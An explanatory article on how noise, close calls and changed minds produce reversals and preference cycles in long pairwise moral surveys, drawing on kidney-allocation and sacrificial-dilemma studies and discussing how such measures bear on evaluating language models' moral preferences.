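# Noise, Fatigue and Test-Retest Reliability in Long Pairwise Moral Surveys

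## Pairwise moral questions, preference cycles and repeated items

A pairwise moral survey is a questionnaire in which respondents must choose between two options in every question, such as which of two patients should get a kidney or which of two acts is worse. Psychologists use these surveys to study moral judgment. Computer scientists use them to build software that makes decisions in line with people's values and, more recently, to examine the moral choices of language models. Some people change their answer when a question is repeated, and some choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. Part of this inconsistency is noise, meaning answers that differ from what the person prefers because of a slip or a lapse of attention. Any remaining inconsistency would be part of people's moral preferences themselves.

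### One kidney, two patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put questions about kidney transplants to members of the public. One kidney is available, two patients need it, and the respondent must say who gets priority. This is one of their harder items:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
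| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Four features favour patient A (the wait, the work hours, the clean record, the weight) and four favour patient B. The respondent cannot answer "it depends" or call it a tie, so psychologists call the format two-alternative forced choice. Other items in the same survey are much easier, with seven of the eight features favouring one patient.

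Researchers like the pairwise format partly because respondents find it intuitive, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Pairwise items also specify the comparison, while rating scales have the known weakness of leaving it to the respondent. Whether a dog is "big" depends on whether one has house pets or all mammals in mind, and *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* argues that a rating of "very wrong" likewise has meaning only relative to whatever else the respondent was thinking of.

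*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually model these answers. They fit a statistical model to a person's choices to reproduce the ordering behind them. Typically, the model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights into a score for each patient. It can then predict the person's choice between two patients they were never asked about. This method assumes that the person has an ordering to recover.

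Pairwise surveys get long quickly as options are added. A set of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 7 options need 21 questions, 10 need 45 and 20 need 190. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked language models, which do not get tired, to compare violations of seven moral principles, among them loyalty, fairness and physical care. They took a one-sentence vignette of each violation from an existing, validated collection. Seven principles make 21 pairs, but the study used six sets of vignettes, in decreasing order of severity, which raised the number to 126. Showing each pair in both orders doubled it to 252.

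With human participants, repeated questions lengthen a survey the most. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), the classic experiment on circular choice, used only five gambles, which make ten pairs. But it showed each pair twenty times, mixed with an equal number of filler choices so that people would not remember their earlier answers. That came to 400 choices per person over five weekly sessions. Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant for 600 kidney decisions over two weeks. In surveys this long, answers may get worse as the survey goes on.

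In the kidney surveys, unlike the vignette surveys, researchers generate most of the patients at random for each question, so three particular patients will almost never appear in all three possible pairs. Such a survey can reveal reversals, because the researchers repeat a few items on purpose, but it can hardly reveal circular choices. Detecting those requires a fixed list of options and an answer on every pair.

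### Transitivity, triads and cycles

Transitivity requires that a respondent who judges x worse than y, and y worse than z, also judge x worse than z. A triad is a set of three options that the respondent has compared in all three pairs. Seven options contain 35 triads if every pair is compared. A triad is a cycle if the respondent judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x.

Wasson and colleagues illustrate a cycle with three military targets of equal military value that differ only in collateral damage. Striking target A would make civilian onlookers witness the deaths of enemy soldiers, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If someone judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits all three judgments, although each may have a good reason behind it. Whichever target is ranked worst, the person has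 judged another to be worse. Numerical scores fail too, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

Preference cycles are a practical problem for anyone who fits a scoring model to the answers. Scores always produce a ranking, so the model's ranking will contradict at least one of the person's answers. Philosophers also object to cycles with the money-pump argument, which is the subject of Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap to a preferred item, and after three swaps will have the original item and less money.

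Comparing three options in pairs takes three questions, which allow eight answer patterns. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) notes that six of the eight are transitive, which makes three options a weak test of transitivity, and recommends larger sets. Seven options allow about 2.1 million patterns, of which only 5,040 correspond to a ranking.

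It would be a mistake to assume that every cycle is a blunder. Tversky described an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer picks the brighter applicant if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. The rule sounds sensible, and it can produce cycles. It carries over easily to kidneys. Suppose a respondent gives the kidney to whoever gains more years of life, but treats a gap of five years or less as too uncertain to count and then goes by time on the waiting list:

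| | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 10 | 9 |
| Patient Y | 15 | 6 |
| Patient Z | 20 | 3 |

The respondent chooses X over Y and Y over Z on waiting time, but chooses Z over X because Z gains ten more years. These choices form a cycle even though the respondent followed one rule throughout and made no mistakes.

### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose a survey compares each pair of X, Y and Z once and the answers form a cycle. The respondent may be using the five-year rule, or may rank X above Y above Z and have misread the last question. Both would produce the same three answers, so the answers alone can't show which happened. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) argues that violations of transitivity do little harm to economic theory if they come from somewhat noisy decisions, but a good deal more if the underlying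 preferences are themselves nontransitive.

Counting the cycles does not solve this problem. A respondent might have a consistent ranking of seven options but give one answer that contradicts it. An error on the top and bottom options creates five cycles, one for each option in between, while an error on two neighbouring options creates none, because the answers still fit a ranking with those two swapped. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, construct a case with 102 options in which reversing one pair creates either one cycle or a hundred, depending on the pair.

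Researchers can tell these two respondents apart by repeating items. The same person sees a repeated item more than once, usually with the two options swapped and the features listed in a new order so that the person does not recognise it. If each of the three pairs comes up ten times, the respondent with the five-year rule will choose Z over X nearly every time, while the one who slipped will choose X over Z perhaps nine times out of ten, and that respondent's apparent cycle will disappear.

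### Choice probability

Repeating an item lets researchers estimate how often a person would choose each option. If someone gives the kidney to patient A on eight showings out of ten, the estimated probability of choosing A on that item is 80%. The other two answers need not reflect new information or a change of heart. Tversky observed that people who face the same choice repeatedly often vary their answer even when their tastes have not shifted systematically, and he attributed this to momentary fluctuations in how they weigh the considerations. He therefore defined a preference for x over y as choosing x more than half the time.

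Even a respondent who chooses option A with 80% probability will give different answers to two showings of the same item 32% of the time, if each showing is independent of the last (0.8 × 0.2 for A then B, plus the same for B then A). A survey that asks once will record the less likely answer from one in five such respondents, and nothing in the data will mark it as unusual.

There are two possible explanations for that 80%. The person may have a fixed preference for A and choose wrongly one time in five. Or the preference may change, so that the person cares mainly about the waiting list on most occasions and about the children on others. Wasson and colleagues stress that variation alone does not prove irrationality in either case.

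The second story can produce a misleading cycle, which Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate with a dissertation adviser. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always agrees to meet a student at whichever of two proposed places is closer. From closest to farthest, the places are the alumni center, library and coffee shop on Mondays; the library, coffee shop and alumni center on Wednesdays; and the coffee shop, alumni center and library on Fridays. Over many meetings, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. That is a cycle by Tversky's majority definition, even though the adviser had a consistent ranking every day. So repeated items are necessary for telling a real cycle from an accident, but a majority count over them can still mislead.

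### Four kinds of inconsistency

The word "inconsistent" gets used for at least four things in this literature, and it helps to keep them apart.

One kind of inconsistency is giving a different answer when an item is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who favours spreading medical resources equally across hospitals on one day and treating as many patients as possible on the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could say which policy the doctor really prefers, if either. How often real respondents do this has to be measured.

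Choosing in a cycle and reversing an answer when a question is repeated are separate problems, and neither implies the other. The respondent with the five-year rule never reverses an answer but always chooses in a cycle. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each about 70% of the time, often reverses answers but still has a clear overall ranking.

Answers can also depend on wording, format or order. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues study whether people's judgment of two actions reverses when only the way of asking changes. A simpler example is a tendency to choose whichever patient appears on the left. This tendency makes a respondent look consistent when survey designers keep the layout fixed, but it produces reversals that look like random error when they shuffle it, as the kidney researchers do.

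Finally, people change their minds. A respondent may decide halfway through a survey that past crimes should not count, and answer differently from then on. The earlier and later answers conflict, but neither is a mistake. Keswani and colleagues call such changes "legitimate", unlike those caused by tiredness or wandering attention. The order of answers to a repeated question can help distinguish a changed mind from noise, since a changed mind should produce a run of A followed by a run of B, whereas noise should scatter the two. The overall proportion doesn't help, because five of each is 50% in any order.

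### How much is noise?

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive, so people must give up either transitivity or some strongly held intuitions. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* that moral intuitions are so error-prone that they would show roughly the observed amount of intransitivity even if the moral truth were transitive. Hanson cited no study, but the claim is testable in principle. Researchers could use repeated items to estimate how often people err, calculate how many preference cycles that error rate would produce, and check whether people produce more. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, by Michel Regenwetter and co-authors, examines whether individual people's moral preferences are transitive.

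The answer affects how to judge a language model that faces the same questions. Researchers can often read a model's choice probability directly from the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2", as Wasson and colleagues did, instead of estimating it from repeated showings. Wording and order remain a problem, so *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses four versions of the prompt and both presentation orders for every pair.

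If noise explains all the cycles in human answers, people's underlying preferences are transitive, and the raw human cycle count is too lenient a benchmark for a model. A model whose choice probabilities themselves formed a cycle, with no mixture of transitive rankings like the adviser's behind them, would lack the transitive preferences that people have. If some human cycles remain after correcting for noise, requiring a flawless ranking would hold the model to a higher standard than people meet.

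## How often people reverse the same moral choice

On an easy kidney item, people give the same answer nearly every time they see it. On a hard one, they depart from their usual answer roughly 10–20% of the time, depending on the item and the study. The chance that someone who sees the item twice will give two different answers is higher. For example, where people depart from their usual answer 14% of the time, their answers to two showings differ about 20% of the time.

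### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with members of the public recruited on Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. Each study had ten sessions of 60 kidney items, with five sessions a week for two weeks. Six of the items appeared in every session. Participants who completed Study One saw each of these ten times, once per session, and those who completed Study Two saw each twenty times, twice per session.

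The patients in Study One differed on four features: decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. Study Two used five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, work hours and weight. Many people dropped out. The researchers analysed the 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and the 52 of 82 in Study Two who had answered at least half of the 600 questions.

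Three of the six repeated items were designed to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. In one of the uncontroversial items in Study Two, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither had elderly dependents, but one had waited seven years instead of one and would work more hours afterwards. That patient got 99.5% of the choices. In the most divisive item, one patient would gain 20 years instead of 10 and work 40 hours a week instead of 20, while the other had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent. The choices split 53 to 47.

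| Repeated items | Choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Deviation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy items | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% | 0.5–1.1% |
| Study One, hard item 1 | 92% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Study One, hard item 2 | 92% | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Study One, hard item 3 | 59% | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Study Two, three easy items | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
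| Study Two, hard item 1 | 63% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| Study Two, hard item 2 | 53% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Study Two, hard item 3 | 72% | 87.9% | 12.1% |

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to an item that match that person's more frequent answer, and the deviation rate is the remaining share. The paper's abstract reports 10–18% instability on controversial items, but no item average exceeds about 14%. Two of the "hard" items in Study One were not very hard, since 92% of the choices went the same way, and people answered them more consistently.

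Consistency varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. On each of the three hard items in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people never varied their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer on every showing of all six items. This is a severe test, because someone who finished Study Two answered repeated items 120 times. A person who slipped on average once in a hundred answers would have only a 30% chance of answering all 120 without a slip.

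Few of the deviations can be misclicks that people noticed. After every choice in Study Two, a window named the patient about to get the kidney and asked the participant to confirm. On the repeated items, people went back less than 2% of the time. They had therefore confirmed their deviating answers, although some may have clicked "yes" out of habit without reading.

### A larger sample with fewer showings

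Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions; 132 completed all five. A session took about 22 minutes, and consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again had 60 items, with six shown twice, so a participant saw each repeated item six to ten times.

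The researchers varied difficulty by changing how many features favored each patient, from seven against one on the two easiest items to four against four on the two hardest. The previous section opened with one of the hardest items. On two intermediate items, the patients were equal on four features and had two advantages each. In one, patient A had no past crimes and did not drink, but was obese and had no children. Patient B had three children and a normal weight, but had committed two serious crimes and had one drink a day.

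On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the item. They were more consistent on the two easiest items than on the other four.

Both ends of that range are higher than in the earlier study, where people almost never changed their answer on an easy item. The items may be part of the reason. Even on one of the easiest, the patient who was worse off on seven features stood to gain five more years of life, so a respondent who cares a lot about years of life could reasonably hesitate. The participants may also have differed, since Boerstler and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier Prolific tasks, which probably selects for careful respondents.

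### From deviations to reversals

Both kidney papers measure how often participants departed from their own more frequent answer. The reversal rate is higher, but the two are easy to confuse because both papers summarise their results as how often participants "changed" or "change" their responses.

Suppose a respondent sees an item six times and picks patient A five times. Response stability is 83% and the deviation rate is 17%. Six showings make 15 pairs, and five of those pairs include the odd answer. If the researchers had shown the item on only two of the six occasions, chosen at random, they would have had a 33% chance of seeing a reversal. This reversal rate is double the deviation rate whenever there is a single odd answer, however many showings there are.

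The general formula uses the same calculation that gave 32% reversals, in the previous section, for a respondent who chooses option A 80% of the time. For a person who errs with probability e on each showing, independently of the others, it is:

P(reversal) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

When e is small this is close to 2e. An error rate of 14% gives a reversal rate of 24%.

That would be the right figure for a hard kidney item if everyone were equally noisy, but they are not, and the differences matter because reversals don't rise in proportion to errors. Imagine two people, one who never errs and one who errs 28% of the time. Their average error rate is 14%. The first never reverses and the second reverses 40% of the time, so their average reversal rate is 20%, not 24%. For a whole group with mean deviation rate m and standard deviation s between people, the formula becomes:

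Average reversal rate = 2[m(1 − m) − s²]

Boerstler and colleagues report a standard deviation of 14 to 15 percentage points on each hard item in Study Two, about the same as the spread between the two imaginary people. With their figures, the formula gives reversal rates of 20%, 19% and 17% for those three items, and 14% for the only item in Study One that divided people. Counting the actual pairs of showings, as in the example with six showings, would add a percentage point or two to each rate.

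Keswani and colleagues plot the spread for each item but don't list the values, so converting their deviation rates to reversal rates is rougher. If everyone had the same deviation rate on an item, rates of 6–20% would mean reversal rates of 11–32%. Differences between people would lower those reversal rates, while correcting for having only six to ten showings would raise them.

The deviation rate estimates how many answers in a one-pass survey are untypical of the people who gave them. For comparisons with studies that asked each question only twice, the reversal rate is the appropriate measure.

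### How stability flatters noisy people

Response stability is the share of showings on which a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%. Even someone who flips a coin on every showing scores above 50% unless heads and tails come up equally often.

| Showings of the item | Coin-flipper's average stability | Coin-flipper's reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 66% | 50% |
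| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 50% |

The distortion shrinks quickly as a person's leaning gets stronger. Someone who chooses A 70% of the time scores about 73% on average over six showings. Still, stability figures from studies with different numbers of showings are not quite comparable. Keswani and colleagues showed each item six to ten times, while Boerstler and colleagues showed items up to twenty times in Study Two, so the participants in the Keswani study look slightly steadier than they would have with more showings. The true gap in stability between the two studies is, if anything, wider than the published one.

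On each hard item in Study Two, eight or nine people had a stability below 70%. (The counts in the paper add up to 55 people per item, three more than the 52 analysed.) Someone who answered an item twenty times by flipping a coin would score below 70% almost nine times in ten. So on each hard item, about one person in seven gave answers that are difficult to tell from chance. They may not have been choosing at random, because someone with a steady 65–35 leaning would often score just as low.

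### Same sitting or different days

People usually complete a survey of a hundred or more pairwise items in one sitting, so its designers would like to know how often respondents reverse themselves within the hour. In the kidney studies, Study Two and the larger study both showed each repeated item twice per session, so the researchers could have compared reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. Neither paper reports that comparison in the main text or the appendices.

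The overall figures mostly reflect answers given on different days. Showing an item twenty times over ten sessions gives 190 pairs of answers, only 10 of them within a session. In the larger study, a participant with three sessions contributes 15 pairs per item, 3 of them within a session.

It could matter a good deal whether people reverse themselves within a session or between sessions. A respondent might choose patient A on all ten showings in the first week, think about it over the weekend, and choose patient B on all ten in the second. Their stability would be 50%, the lowest possible score, and 53% of all pairs of showings would disagree, even though they never reversed themselves within a session. If many participants were a little like this, a reversal rate of 20% would overstate how inconsistent people are in a single sitting. If the reversals are instead momentary noise, the rate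 should be about the same within a session as between sessions. Keswani and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could compare the two rates.

### Beyond the repeated items

Six items is a small sample, and the researchers chose them by hand. To estimate consistency on other comparisons, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. With random forests, which can capture rules more complicated than a weighted sum, the predictions from two sessions of the same person matched an average of 81% of the time in Study One and 80% in Study Two.

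Imprecise model fitting may explain why this result suggests people are less stable than the repeated items do, since a session yields only 60 answers, too few to pin down a model. To estimate the size of this problem, the researchers simulated respondents who follow a strict rule without error. In Study Two, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by elderly dependents, and so on through the remaining features. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated respondents agreed only 88–89% of the time. The fitting could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement found in real people.

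That leaves a gap of seven to nine percentage points, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. The comparison isn't enough to show this, because the invented respondents made no errors. A real person who always decided the same way but made errors at an ordinary rate would also produce models that agree less than 88% of the time.

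Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, 75% of the time in Study One and 73% in Study Two. That left a gap of about six points, which probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. To compare different people, the researchers fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, which gave it up to ten times as much data as a model of a single session, and models fitted to more data have less fitting error.

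### Sacrificial dilemmas

Evidence also comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people by causing one death. The best known is the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Respondents judge whether the agent should take a single action, whereas in a kidney item they choose which of two patients to help.

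In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same people six such dilemmas three times, with 6–8 days between waves. They changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The results for the first two waves cover 288 people. A reversal here means moving from one side of the midpoint to the other.

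| Dilemma | What the agent would do to save five people | Correlation between waves | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% |
| Shark | Lure a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 16% |
| Baby | Smother her own crying baby | 0.74 | 12% |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railroad car | 0.72 | 10% |
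| Transplant | Kill a patient for the organs | 0.61 | 8% |

The average correlation was 0.66 and the average reversal rate 14%. About half of all ratings changed at least a little. Between the second and third waves, with 241 people remaining, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the average reversal rate fell to 12%, ranging from 6% to 17% across individual dilemmas.

Reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few. Between the first two waves, 46% of participants reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33% on one, 16% on two and about 5% on three or more. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, these figures would be 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, which is fairly close to the observed figures.

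### Why a correlation is not a reversal rate

Psychologists usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation and conventionally consider anything above 0.70 adequate. But a correlation can be misleading about how often people reverse their choices. The Transplant dilemma had one of the lowest correlations of the six dilemmas and also the fewest reversals.

A correlation measures how well the differences between people on one occasion predict the differences between them on the next. If nearly everyone agrees, there are few differences to predict, and a handful of changed answers can swamp them. Two imaginary yes-or-no questions, each put twice to 100 people, make this concrete:

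| | Yes both times | No both times | Changed from yes to no | Changed from no to yes | Reversal rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question that divides people | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Question with a clear majority | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.44 |

Ten people changed their answer on each question, yet one looks highly reliable and the other looks unreliable. Transplant is probably like the question with a clear majority, since few people think a surgeon should kill a healthy patient for the organs. The people who reversed on Transplant also moved further, by an average of 4.5 points on the seven-point scale compared with 3.2 to 3.4 on the other dilemmas, and larger changes lower a correlation more.

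People can also reverse their choices when the correlation is high. If everyone had room on the scale to move two points towards "definitely should not" and did so, the correlation would be 1.0, even though everyone who started just on the "should" side would have reversed.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had earlier found the same correlation of 0.66, but they calculated it differently. They asked 122 adults for yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, averaged each person's five answers, and correlated the averages from the two sessions. They concluded that people's judgments were highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication, but theirs is an average of correlations for single dilemmas. Averaging a person's answers first lets opposite changes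 cancel out. A participant who approved of diverting the trolley and disapproved of pushing the man in one session, and did the reverse in the next, would have the same average both times despite reversing on two dilemmas. So 0.66 between averages is weaker evidence of stability on any particular dilemma than 0.66 between single ratings.

Converting any of these correlations into a reversal rate requires knowing how the answers were distributed, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's direct count of reversals is more useful for comparison with the kidney surveys. Their average reversal rate of 14% should be compared with the kidney reversal rate of 17–20%, not with the deviation rate on a hard kidney item, which happens to be the same.

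Much of the remaining difference may come from the midpoint. Between the first two waves, about 6% of ratings changed from "neither" to a side and 5% changed from a side to "neither", and none of these changes count as reversals. In a forced-choice survey, those participants would have had to pick a side both times. If half of them had picked opposite sides in the two waves, the reversal rate would have been close to 20%, and people who chose "neither" twice could have raised it further. This is a guess about how undecided people would choose, but it suggests that people reverse their choices at similar rates on hard kidney items and sacrificial dilemmas.

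### Whose answers, and over how long

All of these participants were lay people answering questions about imaginary cases. Boerstler and colleagues used a small sample concentrated in the United States, and about 95% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were UK nationals. The kidney figures also cover only people who kept returning, and the larger kidney study's results include fewer than a third of its participants. If people who drop out tend to answer less carefully, the reversal rate in an ordinary survey would be higher.

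The gaps between sessions were short, mostly a day or two in the kidney studies and about a week for the sacrificial dilemmas. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire provides some evidence for longer gaps. It asks people how far they agree with general statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reanalysed answers that other researchers had collected from 127 people in three rounds over about three and a half years. In the two and a half years between the first two rounds, 13–20% of people switched between agreeing and disagreeing, depending on the area of morality. Over the following year, 10–15% did. The comparison is loose, because agreeing with a general statement is a different task from judging a dilemma. Still, the reversal rates are about the same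 after two and a half years as after one week, and the longer gap ought to produce far more reversals if they came mainly from views drifting steadily over time.

Neither kidney study included transplant doctors as a group or patients waiting for a kidney. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choices of people with a stake in these decisions might be more or less stable, and for different reasons.

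## Why answers change: close calls, simpler rules and changed minds

Someone who gives a kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Wednesday may have found the two almost equally deserving, so that a small shift of attention changed the choice. They may have started using a different rule, such as considering only years of life gained. Or they may have thought the case over and changed their mind. Each explanation implies something different about which answers people would reverse and whether the new answers would last.

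| Reason for the reversal | Items it would affect | Would the new answer last? |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | Items whose two options the person values almost equally | No, the person would keep going back and forth |
| Different rule | Items on which the old and new rules disagree | Yes, until the rule changes again |
| Changed mind | Items that the new view bears on, even ones the person used to find easy | Usually |

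Slips would affect easy and hard items about equally. Boerstler and colleagues' participants strayed from their usual answer on easy items at most about 1% of the time, so slips can explain very little of the 12–14% rate on hard items in Study Two.

### Measuring how close a call is

It would be circular to call an item close because people reverse themselves on it. Researchers instead estimate closeness from a person's whole set of choices, or from the other items alone, using a Bradley-Terry model. This is a scoring model of the usual kind, with a weight for each feature, and it converts the gap between two patients' priority scores into a choice probability:

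ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = score of A − score of B

Suppose the weights that best fit one respondent's choices are 0.2 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each child. A patient who gains 10 years and has two children scores 3.0, and so does a childless patient who gains 15 years. The model predicts that the respondent would choose each patient half the time. If the childless patient gained 20 years instead, the gap would be 1.0 and the respondent would choose that patient 73% of the time.

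| Gap between the scores | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient | Chance that two showings get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Real respondents follow this pattern to a degree. On the three hard items in Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a person's score gap on an item and their response stability. The relationship is clear, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in stability. Keswani and colleagues define an item's difficulty for a person as the negative of the gap, and found that stability fell as difficulty rose on all six of their repeated items.

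The two analyses have different weaknesses. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, so wavering on a repeated item would itself partly shrink the estimated gap on that item. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by leaving the repeated items out. However, a Bradley-Terry model fits small weights to anyone whose answers are erratic, whatever the cause, which makes every item look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues removed that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since the relationship appears in both studies, neither flaw is likely to explain it.

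Items seem to be hard when the features conflict, however many there are. In Study Two, the patients differed on all five features in one of the easy items and in the three hard ones, yet people gave their usual answer 99% of the time on the easy item and 86–88% of the time on the hard ones. In the larger study, the patients differed on all eight features in both the easiest and the hardest items. These results count against the idea that people lose track when they have to compare many features at once.

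The Bradley-Terry model describes a person with fixed weights whose choices are noisy. Such a person would reverse themselves most on close calls, so random noise alone would make answers less stable on difficult questions. Keswani and colleagues argue from this pattern that instability is not just random noise, but that doesn't follow.

The score gap is a crude measure, though. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a straight line to all six repeated items, the predicted stability at a gap of zero was 86%, whereas someone who answered twenty times by coin toss would average 59%. The line may fit badly near zero, the scores may miss much of what matters to a person, or people may settle near-ties the same way each time.

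### What a forced choice hides

Some respondents would rather not decide close calls. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin 30% of the time.

If those people had picked at random when forced, the more popular patient in each pair would have received about 77% of the forced choices. The group without a coin gave that patient 83%. Assuming the two groups were alike, the people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time. This could mean that each of them had a 71% chance of choosing that patient, and so would reverse themselves on about 41% of repeated pairs. It could equally mean that 71% of them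 would always choose the more popular patient and the rest never would, so nobody would reverse. The study didn't repeat questions, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

Respondents can agree even on a near-tie. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most would flip a coin if given the option. A forced-choice survey would therefore record a one-sided preference where most people see no difference worth acting on.

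People also flip the coin for reasons other than closeness. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several models of when a person would flip. Among the 106 participants who ever used the coin, the rule "flip when the scores are close" fitted best for 29, and "flip when both patients score highly" for 22. A neural network, which predicts answers without showing the reasons for them, fitted best for another 30. Each model had only 20 answers to learn from, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that some people decline to choose because both patients have a strong claim, even if one claim is stronger.

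### Different rules in different sessions

Researchers look for changes of rule by comparing the models fitted to each of a person's sessions, and they call the agreement between these models model stability. Agreement was imperfect even for the rule-followers that Boerstler and colleagues simulated, because one session contains so little information about the later steps of a rule. A session in Study Two had 46 randomly generated pairs, and the two patients would tie on the first two steps, waiting time and elderly dependents, in only about three of them. A model therefore has about three answers to learn the third step from, years of life gained, and models from different sessions will learn it differently.

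With logistic regression, a simpler method than the random forests described earlier, session models agreed 83–85% of the time for real people and 89–90% for simulated people. This gap of about six points is smaller than the gap with random forests, and it too could come from ordinary errors.

Models agreeing less as sessions get further apart would be a better sign of change, because errors and imperfect fitting should affect sessions a day apart and a week apart equally. Keswani and colleagues tested this with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, score 0.6 out of a possible 1. Agreement did fall as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so people's rules seem to have drifted a little over the week or so of the study.

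Keswani and colleagues then split their 404 participants at the median on both response stability and model stability. They also used entropy to measure how evenly each session's model spread importance across the eight features. Entropy is zero if only one feature matters and highest if all eight matter equally.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Spread of importance over features |
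|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Starts low and falls |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Starts higher and falls |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | High, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Highest, and stays high |

The drift towards fewer features occurred in the two groups who rarely changed their answers to repeated items. Their most important feature gained weight as the sessions went on. Dropping features can reverse an answer that depended on them, but it can't explain most of the reversals in this study, because the people who reversed most kept using many features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the drift, and the answers alone fit both. Tired people may fall back on whatever matters most to them, or people may work out what they think by making choices and end up with a simpler rule that they endorse.

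Keswani and colleagues propose that the 153 people who were less stable on both measures significantly changed how much weight they gave different features. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.74 between session number and how far the weights had shifted. But this measure adds up the shifts from every session so far, so it can only rise, even for someone with fixed weights and noisy answers. More convincingly, when they trained a predictive model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for this group increased with time in three of four cases. If these people had only been making random errors at a steady rate, the predictions would have been equally good throughout.

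Keswani and colleagues' interviews with 20 members of the public show how a person's rule might vary from one occasion to the next. In hard cases, eight participants fell back on a single prominent feature. One, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose between two patients by the years of life gained. Another thought the pros and cons of the same two patients cancelled out, went by time on the waiting list, and chose the other patient. If one person went by years gained one day and waiting time another, their answer would reverse, and it would be hard to tell whether this was a close call or a change of rule.

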